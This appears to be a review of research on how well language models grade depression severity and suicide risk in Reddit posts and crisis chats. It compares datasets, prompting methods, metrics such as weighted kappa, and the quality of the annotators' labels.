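*Mental-LLM* (2023) tested six language models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4, on six tasks using Reddit posts about stress, depression and suicide. One task was to assign each post one of the four DepSeverity levels. The main metric was balanced accuracy, the average recall across a task's categories. Without training on the tasks, GPT-4 averaged 7.9 percentage points below Mental-RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained for each task. Fine-tuning Alpaca and another small model, FLAN-T5, on all the tasks improved both considerably.

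Those averages cover all six tasks, so they don't isolate performance on severity. The fine-tuned models may also have had an unfair advantage. Their training data included both DepSeverity and Dreaddit, and DepSeverity's posts come from Dreaddit. Because the two datasets had different test sets, a model may have trained on some test posts with the other dataset's label.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Hanafi, Saad and colleagues, 2024) compared 33 models. The best balanced accuracy for severity on DepSeverity, without examples in the prompt, was GPT-4-Turbo's 39.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The same model reached 59.7% on DEPTWEET. On DepSign, which has three levels, GPT-4 was best with 40.9%, and nine of the 31 models with published severity scores did worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The models did much better at deciding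 whether a DepSeverity post showed any depression at all, and the best was right 76.6% of the time.

Llama 3 70B's score on 1,000 DEPTWEET tweets rose from about 35% to 42% when Hanafi and colleagues added a line repeating the instruction not to explain the answer, a surprising difference for such a small change. Including three labeled examples in the prompt helped most models, but GPT-4-Turbo improved only slightly.

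Kim and colleagues also found that models were better at detecting depression than at grading its severity. GPT-4o separated depressed from non-depressed posts with 96% accuracy, although the non-depressed posts all came from a dataset unrelated to mental health, which probably made the task easier. On HelaDepDet, a dataset with four severity levels, GPT-4o did worse than all the trained classifiers, the best of which was right only 58% of the time.

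The models in these studies are now old. In September 2026, Chen published a comparison of newer ones, and agreement on severity was still low.

### Chen's comparison

Chen tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and two larger ones, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 706 posts from each of two datasets, DepSeverity and DepSign. The models gave a severity level directly, gave one after reasoning (chain-of-thought), or marked symptoms, which a rule then counted (criteria extraction). Chen ran the extraction once with the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and once with the 21 BDI-II items. The table gives quadratic weighted kappa.

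| | Direct | Chain-of-thought | PHQ-9, fixed thresholds | PHQ-9, fitted thresholds | BDI-II, fixed | BDI-II, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DepSeverity** | | | | | | |
| Qwen | 0.288 | 0.340 | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.470 | 0.495 |
| DeepSeek | 0.219 | 0.504 | 0.423 | 0.526 | 0.479 | 0.469 |
| Claude | 0.299 | 0.462 | 0.395 | 0.499 | 0.466 | 0.460 |
| **DepSign** | | | | | | |
| Qwen | 0.162 | 0.112 | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.235 |
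| DeepSeek | 0.109 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.178 | 0.218 |
| Claude | 0.151 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.192 | 0.158 | 0.179 |

The highest kappa is 0.264 on DepSign and 0.526 on DepSeverity. But on DepSeverity, no method was clearly more accurate than labeling every post "minimum", which is correct for 72.7% of posts.

With direct prompts, the models' errors were mostly ratings that were too high. They rated 47% to 77% of posts above the annotators' level, depending on the model and dataset. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason before it answers, cut this to between 18% and 24% for the two larger models on DepSeverity, and to 54% on DepSign. Qwen didn't benefit in the same way, and on DepSign chain-of-thought raised its share of overrated posts from 67% to 77% and lowered its kappa.

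### What 600 labels are worth

Criteria extraction looks like the best method on DepSeverity only when its thresholds are fitted. With the PHQ-9 symptoms and fitted thresholds, it beat chain-of-thought by 0.149 for Qwen, 0.022 for DeepSeek and 0.037 for Claude. With fixed thresholds, it trailed by 0.018, 0.081 and 0.067. The models' symptom marks were identical in both cases, and only the thresholds differed. Chen had fitted the fitted thresholds to 600 labeled posts.

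Comparing the chain-of-thought prompt with fitted extraction is unfair because only fitted extraction had access to those labels.

For a fairer test, Chen used the same 600 posts to find the best way to relabel each prompt's answers. The larger models' chain-of-thought answers barely improved, because in three of four cases it was best to leave them unchanged. Extraction still had no clear lead. Direct prompts gained more, with DeepSeek rising from 0.219 to 0.330 on DepSeverity. But DeepSeek reached 0.504 on the same posts when it reasoned first, without using any labels.

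Qwen was an exception on DepSeverity, where fitted extraction was still 0.109 ahead after relabeling raised Qwen's chain-of-thought kappa to 0.379. Marking symptoms one at a time may therefore help a small model. On DepSign, relabeling nearly doubled Qwen's chain-of-thought kappa, from 0.112 to 0.219, and left no clear gap with fitted extraction. The best relabeling on DepSign never assigned the label "severe".

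Kim and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. They trained their classifiers on labeled posts but gave GPT-4o none, so some of the classifiers' advantage must come from the labels.

Criteria extraction gives more consistent answers than chain-of-thought. When Chen repeated the DepSeverity test with the two larger models, 105 and 132 of the 706 labels changed with chain-of-thought, compared with 21 and 29 with extraction. Kappa changed by at most 0.022, so it is a poor guide to how often a particular writer's level would change.

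### Better agreement, more missed severe posts

The methods with the highest kappas were often the worst at finding severe posts. This table shows how many severe posts each method placed at a lower level.

| | Direct | Chain-of-thought | PHQ-9, fixed | PHQ-9, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DepSeverity (56 severe)** | | | | |
| Qwen | 29 | 34 | 56 | 43 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 42 | 55 | 49 |
| Claude | 33 | 41 | 55 | 49 |
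| **DepSign (50 severe)** | | | | |
| Qwen | 13 | 10 | 47 | 48 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 16 | 42 | 49 |
| Claude | 17 | 19 | 42 | 36 |

With a direct prompt on DepSeverity, DeepSeek missed only 16 severe posts but correctly labeled just 32% of the 513 "minimum" posts. With fitted extraction, it correctly labeled 84% of the "minimum" posts, roughly 270 more, but missed 33 more severe posts. Kappa still rose from 0.219 to 0.526 because severe posts are rare and false alarms had been so common.

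With a direct prompt, Qwen labeled 444 of the 706 posts in the DepSign test set severe, including 37 of the 50 that annotators had labeled severe. Only 8% of the posts it labeled severe were therefore severe according to the annotators, compared with 7% of the whole test set. A moderator who used these labels to decide what to read first would do little better than picking posts at random.

Chen also had the models mark the nine symptoms and then choose a severity level themselves. On DepSeverity, they missed 40 to 44 severe posts this way, about as many as with ordinary chain-of-thought. When Chen instead applied the fixed rule to the same marks, the number rose to 55 or 56. The additional misses came from the rule, not from having the models mark symptoms. The rule counts a passing remark about tiredness and a description of being unable to get out of bed as one symptom each, while a model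 choosing a level can take the difference into account.

The marks can be more useful as inputs to a trained model than as a count. Chen trained a simple statistical model on them, giving extra weight to rare levels. On DepSeverity it missed only 14 to 26 severe posts, with a kappa between 0.421 and 0.454. Fitted thresholds gave a higher kappa, but many developers would accept the loss. Chen fitted the thresholds to maximize kappa, and a different target would suit a developer who cares most about severe posts.

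### Five symptoms as "severe"

Chen's fixed rule labels a post severe at five symptoms, which is too lenient by DSM-5's standard because the manual requires that many even for a mild episode. But these posts mention so few symptoms that the rule is far too strict for them. It missed at least 42 of the 50 severe posts in DepSign and nearly all of those in DepSeverity.

Moving the rule closer to the manual reduced agreement. Chen's seven-symptom version, which also raised the other thresholds, lowered kappa on DepSeverity to 0.231 for DeepSeek, 0.223 for Claude and 0.117 for Qwen.

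The fitted threshold for "severe" varied by dataset and model, though it should have stayed near five symptoms if five marked a real boundary in the annotators' labels. On DepSeverity, the threshold was two symptoms for Qwen and three for the other models. On DepSign, it was six for Qwen and DeepSeek and four for Claude.

The BDI-II results are further evidence against the five-symptom boundary. Chen applied the same thresholds to that questionnaire's 21 items, so any five items made a post severe. DSM-5 doesn't support this rule, but on DepSeverity every model had a higher kappa with it than with the original rule, so the original rule's agreement with the labels can't depend much on its clinical origin. Chen also tried the BDI-II's own bands, scaled down to fit yes-or-no marks. Kappa on DepSeverity was then at most 0.110, because the posts showed too few items to reach the higher bands.

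The cutoff of five could still be useful if it were labeled "possible major depression", which would describe the posts that reach it better than "severe". In Chen's tests, every such post included low mood or loss of interest, and a major depressive episode requires at least one of these.

### The same posts in English and Chinese

A model can also grade the same post differently in another language. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sort posts into four severity levels in English and in Chinese. They translated both the posts and the instructions, ran each post 30 times in each language and kept the most common answer. Their prompts defined every level, unlike Chen's.

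Accuracy was similar in the two languages. GPT-4o scored 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, and Qwen3 scored 44.7% and 41.7%. But the Chinese ratings were lower, by an average of 0.082 of a level for GPT-4o and 0.040 for Qwen3. A shift of 0.082 is equivalent to about eight posts in every 100 moving down one level.

The difference is small, but it mostly affected moderate and severe posts, where a lower rating is most likely to matter. GPT-4o underrated 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17.

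Both models rated posts too high on average in both languages. Their ratings were lower in Chinese, which brought the average error closer to zero, but mean absolute error rose slightly, from 0.766 to 0.782 for GPT-4o and from 0.817 to 0.859 for Qwen3. The two measures moved in opposite directions because underrated posts cancel out overrated ones in the average error.

Xu and Hu suggest that the models have picked up different social attitudes from text in each language. The same models generally gave more stigmatizing answers to Chinese versions of questionnaires about mental illness. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether stigma causes the lower severity ratings, and translation may make posts sound milder. With a different translation program, the gap in underrated posts shrank to 24 against 15 for GPT-4o, but was still 33 against 10 for Qwen3. The study also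 doesn't measure how well the models grade posts originally written in Chinese, whose writers may describe depression differently, for example with more emphasis on physical symptoms.

### A severity index built from emotions

Some researchers avoid severity labels altogether and write their own scoring formula. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, had models mark eight emotions or states in a post as present (1) or absent (0). They then calculated

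S = 3 × suicide intent + 2 × hopelessness + 2 × worthlessness + sadness + emptiness + loneliness + anger + cognitive dysfunction

A score of 0 or 1 means minimal depression, 2 to 4 mild, 5 or 6 moderate, and 7 or more severe. The highest possible score is 12, although the paper gives it as 13.

Gulino and Petrucci chose the weights using their own judgment. They gave hopelessness and worthlessness two points because they associate these symptoms with a worse prognosis, and suicide intent three because it needs immediate attention. They cite DSM-5-TR and a review of hopelessness as a risk factor for suicide. These reasons support taking the symptoms seriously but don't establish that one is worth exactly two or three times as much as another. The cut-offs are "modeled after" those of the PHQ-9 and BDI-II, but nobody in the study filled in either questionnaire.

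The formula also produces odd results. A post that expresses only suicide intent scores 3, which counts as mild depression. If it also expresses sadness, it scores 4, which is still mild. The paper's sample output has no suicide intent but scores 7, which counts as severe, because the model marked hopelessness, worthlessness, sadness, loneliness and cognitive dysfunction. Poor sleep, appetite changes, fatigue and loss of interest don't count toward the score, although each is a DSM-5 symptom of depression.

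Gulino and Petrucci tested only the emotion marks. Their best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a macro F1 of 0.70 against human labels, which is respectable for a model that wasn't trained on the task. But the severity levels could still be wrong even if a model marked every emotion correctly.

They also applied the index to 469,692 Reddit posts. About 43% of posts in a depression forum scored as severe, compared with about 3% in an anxiety forum. The index should score the depression forum higher, but a simple count of sad words might have found the same difference. They also cite as support that suicide intent was especially common among posts scoring above 7, but this is close to circular because suicide intent adds three points to the score. They leave comparison with clinical diagnoses to future work.

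### Knowing the criteria and applying them

A model can do well on tests of psychiatric knowledge and still grade depression severity poorly. In Hanafi and colleagues' evaluation, Llama 3.1 405B answered 91.2% of multiple-choice psychiatry questions correctly but had a balanced accuracy of only 33.0% on DepSeverity.

*MENTALBENCH* (2026) examines this difference with 24,750 invented cases. Its developers worked with psychiatric experts to turn the DSM-5 rules for 23 disorders into a structured database, then had language models write cases from it. The rules used to build each case determine the correct diagnosis, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's impression of the text. The table shows how often three of the strongest models gave exactly the right answer.

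| Type of case | Correct answer | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary with complete information | One disorder | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Informal account with some details missing | One disorder | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| Account that fits two disorders | Both | 22% | 15% | 35% |
| Account with a detail that rules one out | One disorder | 70% | 75% | 60% |

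The models clearly contain knowledge of the criteria, and informal language lowered their scores only slightly. Their scores fell when they had to judge how far the evidence narrowed the diagnosis. When a case fitted two disorders, the leading models tended to choose only one. Many open models made the opposite mistake and kept a disorder that the case had ruled out. All the models did well on cases of this second type when the prompt told them to choose exactly one answer. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out how many diagnoses were still possible.

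This matters for forum posts, which usually leave several possibilities open. The models in *MENTALBENCH* found persistent depressive disorder especially hard, apparently because they had trouble using its duration to distinguish it from major depression. Posts often don't mention duration, but most severity prompts still require the model to pick a level.

The benchmark tests whether a model can choose the right disorder, not how severe it is, so a high score wouldn't prove that the model can tell mild from moderate depression. The cases are also tidier than real posts because language models wrote them to contain particular evidence, though two experts rated a sample of 220 as realistic. The newest models tested date from late 2025, and later ones may do better.

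### Weak models or weak labels?

A low kappa could mean that a model classifies posts badly or that the labels are poor. Some of the errors must come from the models. DeepSeek's kappa on DepSeverity was 0.219 with a direct prompt and 0.504 with chain-of-thought, on the same posts and labels. Poor labels can't explain that difference, or why a model's answer changes when someone translates the post or runs the same prompt again. Chen's tests ran without the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may understate what the models can do.

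Better symptom detection doesn't seem to improve agreement with the severity labels, though. When Chen prompted DeepSeek to mark symptoms more readily, it marked 60% more of them on DepSeverity, but its kappa with fitted thresholds fell from 0.526 to 0.507.

The evidence against the labels is strongest for DepSeverity. A classifier that used only word frequencies, trained on 2,824 labeled posts, reached a kappa of 0.374, higher than any model with a direct prompt. Chen's blind reading also matched the labels poorly. Different boundaries between severity levels don't fully explain the mismatch, because the correlation between Chen's ranking and the annotators', which ignores boundaries, was only 0.251, compared with 0.435 on DepSign.

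Results on DepSign are harder to interpret. On the posts that Chen reread, two models using chain-of-thought had kappas of 0.395 and 0.368 with the dataset's labels, and Chen agreed with the labels about as well. These kappas are higher than the models' scores on the full test set, probably because the sample had a different mix of severity levels. The sample is too small to show that Chen and the models were equally good, but it gives no sign that a careful human reader would do much better. The dataset's deleted posts weren't lowering the models' scores either, since every score fell by 0.019 to 0.069 when Chen left them out.

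The two experts who labeled DepSign agreed with each other much more, although their kappa is unweighted and so isn't directly comparable. They also had a set of written rules that neither Chen nor the models used, such as calling a post severe if it expresses more than one disorder. Knowledge of psychiatry would give a model no reason to guess this rule. Some of the disagreement on DepSign therefore probably comes from different definitions of "severe" rather than from misread posts or careless labeling.

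Researchers could easily test whether the models mainly lacked the annotators' definitions by putting the DepSign rules in the prompt. If they did, kappa should rise substantially. If it stayed near 0.2, the models misreading posts or inconsistent labels would be more likely explanations. The same test isn't possible for DepSeverity without its annotation documents, so several clinicians would have to relabel a sample of its posts instead.

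## How well do models reproduce suicide risk levels that experts read from text?

On some datasets, models match suicide risk labels much more closely than they match depression severity labels. Chen's highest kappa for depression was 0.526, while five language models scored between 0.83 and 0.88 on posts that annotators had sorted using the Columbia screener's questions. Scores are much lower on longer posts and real crisis chats. Much of the difference comes from researchers' choice of texts and metrics.

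### Short posts on a seven-level scale

Patil and colleagues asked each model to work through the six screener questions for a post and then choose a level from 0 to 6. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on labeled posts.

| Model | Accuracy | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.733 | 0.876 | 0.450 |
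| GPT (o3-mini) | 0.728 | 0.869 | 0.488 |
| Mistral (Pixtral Large) | 0.713 | 0.877 | 0.440 |
| Llama | 0.656 | 0.844 | 0.605 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.596 | 0.832 | 0.629 |
| Support vector machine | 0.558 | 0.650 | 0.896 |

Gemini's kappa is 0.83 even though it assigned the wrong level to two in five posts. Shuffled answers on a seven-level scale would often be wrong by three or four levels, so a one-level error lowers kappa only slightly.

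Patil and colleagues report that most errors were between neighboring levels, but their averages suggest that larger errors were also common. Claude mislabeled 26.7% of the posts, and its mean absolute error across all posts was 0.450, so its wrong labels were off by 1.7 levels on average. Together with its mean squared error of 1.04, this means that at least three in ten of its errors were larger than one level.

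The posts were also unusually short, because Patil and colleagues used only those with fewer than 128 words, including the title, to save computing costs. *Evaluating Transformer Models for Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk, 2024) reports an average of 174 words for the labeled training posts in the 2024 IEEE Cup, and 339 words for those labeled "attempt". A 128-word limit therefore probably removes many of the most serious posts. The dataset also includes posts unrelated to suicide, such as a cheerful message about loving Reddit, which all five models put at level 0. Such easy posts raise kappa because they are far from the top of the scale.

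The paper is careless in places. Its abstract mentions six models, but its methods section describes only five, so the sixth may be the support vector machine. The caption to its error charts refers to seven machine translation models, which seems to be left over from another paper. The scores may still be correct, but they need to be replicated, preferably with posts of ordinary length.

### A moderation service and a psychiatrist's prompt

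Many apps already check messages with a moderation service, software that flags content that breaks a platform's rules. OpenAI's service gives each message several self-harm scores between 0 and 1. Krishnan and colleagues tested whether these scores could separate their four risk levels: indicator, ideation, behavior and attempt. They chose cut-offs of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.70 from the distribution of scores across the same 516 posts. In a second version, they used a weighted average of three of the scores.

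They also gave language models a prompt written by Kim, the psychiatrist who labeled the posts. The prompt defines each level in one line and gives four short examples. In the table, "high-risk F1" measures how well a method separates the two higher levels from the two lower ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Kappa | High-risk F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, cut-offs | 0.504 | 0.377 | 0.567 | 0.850 |
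| OpenAI moderation, weighted | 0.494 | 0.395 | 0.604 | 0.860 |
| GPT-4o | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.625 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.505 | 0.631 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.524 | 0.520 | 0.656 | 0.773 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.494 | 0.498 | 0.684 | 0.855 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.696 | 0.836 |

The moderation service has the best high-risk F1, at 0.860, but a program that called every post high-risk would score 0.787, because Kim placed 335 of the 516 posts at the two higher levels. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 both scored below 0.787. Every post came from a suicide forum, so the service's score also doesn't show how well it finds suicidal messages among ordinary ones, as Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge.

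On the four levels, the prompted models did clearly better than the weighted moderation scores. The 95% confidence interval for macro F1 was 0.519 to 0.599 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.354 to 0.439 for the moderation scores. Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, cost about seven times as much per post as Haiku but scored lower on every metric in the table.

The reason the prompt worked is less clear. Kim wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels. He finished the prompt before labeling any posts, so he couldn't have adjusted it to fit particular labels. But the prompt gave the language models his definitions, which the moderation service didn't have. For example, Kim counts a goodbye message as an attempt and considering a method as behavior. A system without his definitions could recognize danger well and still classify such posts differently.

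Some of the gap between 0.395 and 0.562 therefore reflects access to the definitions. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with one clinician, which isn't the same as being more correct. They also tried three versions of the prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and macro F1 stayed between 0.508 and 0.526, but all three versions included the definitions. They say they would first add a test with a prompt that names the levels without defining them. They would also like a second team of clinicians to write its own definitions and label the posts independently.

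For a platform that wants to respond differently to four levels of risk, the study still supports giving a language model definitions of those levels, because dividing a moderation score into four ranges works poorly.

### When reasoning helps

Krishnan and colleagues also asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering. They tried this on the Reddit posts and on 405 single sentences that a clinician wrote to represent the different levels.

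| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Posts, direct | Posts, with reasoning | Sentences, direct | Sentences, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.591 | 0.450 | 0.721 | 0.765 |
| Macro F1 | 0.562 | 0.435 | 0.671 | 0.685 |
| Kappa | 0.696 | 0.468 | 0.878 | 0.830 |
| High-risk F1 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.879 | 0.852 |

Reasoning made every score worse on the posts. On the sentences, it raised accuracy but lowered kappa, because the model made fewer but larger errors. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, had the highest kappa on the sentences (0.896) but was average on the posts.

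Krishnan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps a model resolve ambiguity in a short text but leads it away from the definitions in a long one. A single sentence usually contains only one sign of risk, while a long post might mention an argument, a friend's death, a bad year in college and a wish not to wake up. A model that discusses all of these has more chances to give weight to something the definitions don't treat as decisive.

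This explanation is plausible but untested. The posts and the sentences differ in who wrote them and how they were labeled, as well as in length. The reasoning prompt also included four specific questions for the model to answer, and these may have caused the drop. Reasoning doesn't always hurt performance on Reddit posts, since it improved the larger models' depression ratings in Chen's tests. Researchers could test the explanation by shortening the same posts without changing their risk level.

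Adding labeled examples to the prompt helped more. Krishnan and colleagues set aside 64 posts to use as examples and tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 452. Kappa rose from 0.698 without examples to a peak of 0.769 with about 32. Macro F1 barely changed, so the examples mainly made the errors smaller.

### Training on labeled posts

In the 2024 Cup, Pokrywka and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o worked much better than prompting it. They first gave the model either 100 or 500 labeled posts as examples and asked it to explain each answer. Both prompts scored a weighted F1 of 0.589 on the 100 preliminary test posts (weighted F1 averages the F1 for each risk level in proportion to its number of posts). Fine-tuning the same model on about 450 posts raised this to 0.736, and combining three fine-tuned models raised it to 0.748. On the final test set, the combination scored 0.755 and came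 second among 13 teams, behind the winner's 0.761.

The comparison puts prompting at some disadvantage. The prompt named the four levels but didn't define them, so GPT-4o had to infer the Cup's boundaries between them from the examples. It also had to explain its answers, a requirement that lowered scores on Krishnan and colleagues' posts. The test had only 100 posts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though a 16-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

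Krishnan and colleagues found that trained classifiers did not outperform prompted language models, but they trained only small classifiers. The best one, which used embeddings from a model trained on mental health forums, had a macro F1 of 0.487. Another used only word frequencies and had an accuracy of 0.568, higher than every language model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Its macro F1 was only 0.400 because it never labeled a post "ideation", the rarest level. The Cup results suggest that a fine-tuned large model might have done better with a similar number of posts.

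Training a model on general mental health text seems to help less. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and six built for mental health or medicine on the five-level dataset from Gaur and colleagues.

| Model | Macro F1, five levels | F1, any risk or none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.569 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.528 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.477 | 0.813 |
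| GPT-4o-mini | 0.476 | 0.766 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.462 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.432 | 0.779 |
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 0.345 | 0.731 |
| PsycoLLM (mental health) | 0.246 | 0.733 |

The other four specialized models had macro F1 scores between 0.217 and 0.267. PsycoLLM was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4.5 at telling whether someone was at any risk, but much worse at choosing the level. Model size may explain some of the low scores, since an 8-billion-parameter version of Meditron3 scored 0.252 and the 70-billion version scored 0.345. But Krishnan and colleagues cite a study of 127 open models in which versions tuned for mental health or medicine were not reliably better than the models they were built from.

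Xiong and colleagues name GPT-5.1 as the best model for judging severity, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the five levels in their own results. More importantly, they treat the dataset as a test of the Columbia scale. A model could apply the scale correctly and still lose points for failing to separate "supportive" from "indicator", two levels that aren't on the scale. The dataset also dates from 2019, so some models may have seen its labels in training.

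### Passive, active and past ideation

CRADLE Bench tests whether models can tell passive from active ideation and current from past. Byun and colleagues gave 15 models the annotators' guidelines and a few difficult examples. The table shows F1 for seven of the models, with the number of test posts for each label.

| Model | Active, ongoing (54) | Passive, ongoing (77) | Active, past (11) | Passive, past (4) |
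|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.937 | 0.882 | 0.783 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.927 | 0.820 | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.922 | 0.868 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
| GPT-5 | 0.899 | 0.867 | 0.846 | 0.889 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.883 | 0.826 | 0.545 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.733 | 0.582 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.648 | 0.623 | 0.308 | 0 |

The best models did well on ongoing ideation, and all but one of the 15 had a higher F1 for active than for passive ideation. These scores are much higher than those on Krishnan and colleagues' posts, but the task is easier. Many of the CRADLE posts describe other crises, such as domestic violence or harassment, and most of these are easy to rule out because they don't mention suicide. Models also have to distinguish only two kinds of ideation. GPT-5 and Claude may have gained a little more from how Byun and colleagues corrected the test labels.

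The test had too few posts with past ideation to rank the models. Only four posts showed past passive ideation. Six of the 15 models missed all four and so had an F1 of 0, while GPT-5 found all four and wrongly gave the label to one other post. The results for past active ideation are only slightly more informative, as they rest on 11 posts. GPT-5 and Gemini found all 11, while the strongest open model, gpt-oss-120b, found five. A larger test would be worthwhile because a system that overlooks past ideation will also overlook some people who have been in danger before.

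Google's content filter blocked 14 of the 600 posts, so Gemini returned no label for them. Byun and colleagues left these posts out of Gemini's main scores. Counting them as errors lowers the share of posts with exactly the right labels from 78.2% to 76.3%. The drop is small, but in an app the filter would block some of the messages that the system is supposed to assess.

Byun and colleagues also combined GPT-5, Claude and Gemini by majority vote. This raised the share of posts with exactly the right labels from 82.2% for Claude alone to 84.5%, but hardly changed the scores for ongoing ideation. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, a vote among three models had a macro F1 of 0.542, below the 0.562 for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. Voting probably lowered the score there because the other two models were considerably weaker than Haiku and could outvote it, whereas GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were about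 equally good.

### Crisis chats with young people

Forum posts differ from the conversations in which a counselor might use a risk level. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) used chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25. Four counselors rated each person on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, a checklist of 16 risk factors. Hopelessness, depression, a suicide plan, a recent loss and a previous attempt count three points each, and the other factors count one. A total of up to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 moderate, 9 to 11 high, and 12 or more very high.

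Thomas and colleagues chose 25 female users at each risk level, all aged 14 or over and seeking help for themselves. The model, a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B, answered yes or no for each risk factor 30 times, and the majority answer counted. A program then added up the points. The table shows the share of people at each level whom the model classified correctly when its randomness setting was zero.

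| Counselors' level | Direct prompt | With reasoning | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderate | 25% | 40% | 42% |
| High | 5% | 23% | 48% |
| Very high | 6% | 30% | 31% |

With the direct prompt, the model correctly rated nearly all the low-risk people as low risk, but it also gave that rating to about half of the others. It recognized only 4% of suicide plans. Even with the best prompt, it correctly classified fewer than a third of the people at very high risk.

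Such misses can lower the risk level that the scoring rules assign. For example, someone who is depressed, has recently lost a parent, has attempted suicide before and now has a plan scores 12 points, which is very high risk. If the model misses the plan and the attempt, the score drops to 6, which is moderate risk.

The model may have missed some factors because its input didn't include the relevant messages. For each question, a search program selected only the five passages that seemed most relevant. People at very high risk had sent a median of 370 messages, compared with 74 for people at low risk, so the search was more likely to leave out their key messages. But the model also made mistakes about passages it was given. One of its explanations stated that the person had confirmed a suicide plan, then concluded that there was no explicit sign of current suicidal thoughts.

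Repeating the ratings didn't reveal these problems. The direct prompt gave perfectly consistent results for the two higher levels, mainly because it almost never assigned them. Thomas and colleagues report an agreement of 0.75 between this setup and the counselors on who was at very high risk, even though the model identified only 6% of those people. The calculation pools 30 model ratings with four human ratings per person, so the model's agreement with itself may account for much of the figure.

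It isn't clear which prompt is best, because an appendix to an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*, gives very different numbers. In the appendix, the direct prompt identified 12% of the people at low risk, compared with 93% in the later version, and the reasoning prompt did better than the prompt with examples at every risk level. But in both versions, every prompt missed more than half of the people at very high risk.

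Mixtral is an old and fairly small model, so these results don't show how current models would do. The study is still valuable because it used whole conversations with people in crisis. Repeating it with a newer model that reads the entire conversation would show how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the search program.

### Why sentences written for a test are easier

Krishnan and colleagues gave the same models the same prompt for both of their datasets, which allows a direct comparison between real and constructed text. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.625 on the Reddit posts and 0.829 on the clinician's sentences, and GPT-5.5's was 0.631 and 0.896. Every prompted model had a kappa of at least 0.80 on the sentences.

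One reason is that 180 of the 405 sentences have nothing to do with suicide. They express happiness, sadness, anger or no feeling, as in "My shoes are tied." They count as "indicator", the lowest level. The other 225 consist of 90 at the ideation level, 90 at the behavior level and 45 at the attempt level.

A kappa above 0.8 on these sentences isn't evidence that a model can grade suicide risk, because a program that recognizes whether a sentence is about suicide but can't judge severity at all could score that high. Such a program might label the 180 unrelated sentences "indicator" and all the others "behavior". It would be one level too high on 90 sentences and one level too low on 45, so its squared errors would total 135. If its answers were shuffled, the expected total would be 855. Its kappa would be 1 − 135/855 ≈ 0.84, about as high as most of the language models' scores. Its macro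 F1 would be only 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.74 for the language models, so they were clearly doing more than recognizing the topic.

The clinician also chose a category before writing each sentence and worded the sentence to fit it. But people write forum posts for their own reasons, and a psychiatrist then has to find the level that fits best. A post can contain signs of several levels, or leave out the detail that would decide between two.

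Krishnan and colleagues also left out 45 sentences that the clinician had deliberately made ambiguous. This is reasonable, since those sentences have no correct label, but a system in real use can't skip unclear messages. Ambiguity was also a problem in *MENTALBENCH*, where models struggled with cases that fitted two disorders.

The moderation service did worse on the constructed sentences, where its high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the service rating too many low-risk sentences as high, but it must also have missed some high-risk ones. A third of the sentences are at the two higher levels, so a service that caught all of them would have an F1 of at least 0.50, even if it flagged every other sentence too. The reported figures imply that it missed more than 20 of the 135 high-risk sentences. Calm, short statements of a plan may not resemble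 the content it was built to flag.

Researchers can use constructed text to test what affects a model's rating, by changing one detail, such as whether the writer intends to act, and checking whether the model assigns a different risk level. But the model's scores on constructed text shouldn't be used to predict how it will perform on real messages.

### Which levels models confuse

In several studies, models had trouble distinguishing general distress from suicidal thoughts. In Patil and colleagues' test, Mistral and Gemini rated some posts without suicidal content at level 1 or 2. Ideation was also the hardest level for every method that Krishnan and colleagues tried, with an F1 of at most 0.324. There were only 54 ideation posts. Kim's definition of ideation also includes hopelessness without a wish to be dead, so a model that follows the Columbia scale would put some of these posts at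 a lower level.

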